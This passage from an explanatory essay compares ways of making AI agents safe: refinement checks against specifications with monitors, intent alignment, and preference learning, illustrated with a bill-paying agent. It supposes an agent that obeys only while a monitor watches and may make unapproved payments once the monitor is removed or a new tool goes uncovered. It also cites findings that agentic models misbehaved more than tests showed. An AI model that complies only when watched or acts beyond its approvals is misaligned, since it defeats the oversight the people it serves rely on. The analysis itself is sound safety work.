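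Spizzirri thinks motive matters because a system that responds to moral reasons should behave well in unfamiliar situations, while one trained to earn a reward may stop behaving well when the reward and the reasons diverge. Similarly, a lookup table and a calculator may both return 2 for 1 + 1, but only the calculator can add numbers that nobody put in the table. As evidence, Spizzirri cites 2025 findings by Lynch and colleagues that models with tools and more independence misbehaved much more often than ordinary evaluations had suggested. These findings support the claim that good behaviour in tests may not last, but they are weaker support for the claim that fixed specifications go out of date, because a model can break a specification that is still current.

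Conformity to a specification doesn't depend on motive, which is an advantage for someone who has to use an agent they don't trust. A monitor's guarantee holds even for CHAOS. It would be much less useful if people first had to discover the language model's motives, which they have no dependable way to do. Spizzirri offers no test for telling real responsiveness to moral reasons from a good imitation, and regards current methods for examining a network's internals as insufficient for the most advanced models. The defence of guaranteed safe AI describes the aim as containing a powerful AI while getting useful work out of it, not changing the AI's goals.

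Not distinguishing between the two agents becomes a defect when conditions change. If the company removes the monitor, or adds a payment tool that the monitor doesn't cover, the obedient agent keeps asking for approval, but TEMPTED may not. A company choosing between them has good reason to prefer the obedient one, even if both passed the same check of the whole system.

### Intent alignment and preference learning

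An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants. Such an AI might still break its specification, for example by misunderstanding an instruction and paying a bill without approval. TEMPTED with a monitor is the opposite case, because it meets its specification without being intent-aligned.

Preference learning is an attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour optimal, but the behaviour alone does not determine which reward function is right. A reward of zero for every outcome makes all behaviour optimal, much as STOP trace-refines every specification, so researchers need further assumptions to exclude it. In an assistance game, the AI treats the person's utility function as unknown and learns about it through interaction, which gives the AI a reason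 to accept correction.

Suppose a user has approved 200 electricity bills in a row. A preference learner might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the user wants the bills paid and would rather not be asked. But the user may have stopped reading the requests, or may value the chance to refuse a bill that looks wrong. As Spizzirri notes, a choice can express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case. Spizzirri also objects that assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one.

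| Approach | What it takes as given | What people can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | a specification and a model of the system | whether any modelled run breaks the specification | whether the specification expresses what people want |
| Intent alignment | that the AI has goals and the user has wishes it can understand | behaviour in tests and, to a limited extent, internal workings | whether the same goals guide the AI elsewhere |
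| Preference learning | that choices are evidence of preferences, usually in the form of a utility function | how well the learned preferences predict new choices | whether people would endorse those preferences on reflection |

A developer could use all three in one agent. The specification could require approval for every payment, while learned preferences determine which bills the agent presents first. A mistake in the learned preferences would then annoy the user but could not cause an unapproved payment. The defence of guaranteed safe AI proposes a similar division, in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states.

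Intent alignment would help with what a monitor cannot enforce, such as whether the language model finishes the task and writes an honest report.

Learned preferences could also help people draft the specification, as long as somebody reviews the draft. If the agent infers its own rules and nobody else approves them, the refinement check only compares the agent with its own guess about the user.

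### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the dispute would disappear if people stopped using the word "alignment". Two people can agree on every fact about the agent that paid the forged invoice, including that it was trying to help, and expect the same behavior from it, but still disagree about whether it was aligned.

The word "guarantee" causes similar confusion. Dickson attacks the idea that a proof could establish a failure rate of zero in the physical world, and would find claims about rough estimates much more reasonable. The defence replies that it never promised complete safety, and that a guarantee may be a bound on a probability within a stated model. They still disagree about the narrower question of how reliable such bounds could be.

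Other disagreements concern facts, and evidence could change people's minds about them:

| Factual question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How much dangerous behaviour can people specify in advance? | how many later incidents the existing specifications would have excluded |
| Can a world model be safe to rely on and still allow useful work? | how often the world does something the model excluded, and how many harmless actions the verifier rejects |
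| Do systems that comply in tests also comply elsewhere? | trials in unfamiliar settings, with monitors that record violations in a sandbox instead of blocking them |
| Can people revise specifications quickly enough? | the time between noticing a fault in a rule and running a system verified against the new one |

Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries are relevant to the last question, because proofs that take less work make it quicker to re-verify a system after a change. They have little bearing on whether anyone can specify manipulation, or whether an obedient model will stay obedient without its monitor.

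Deciding who writes the specification raises a different kind of disagreement. A bank, its customers and a regulator might agree on what every term means and on the probability of every outcome, yet want different limits on what a payment agent may do. Ammann's programme funds research on how such groups could deliberate and bargain over acceptable risks. A refinement check can show each group what a proposed rule would permit, but the groups still have to decide whose objections count.
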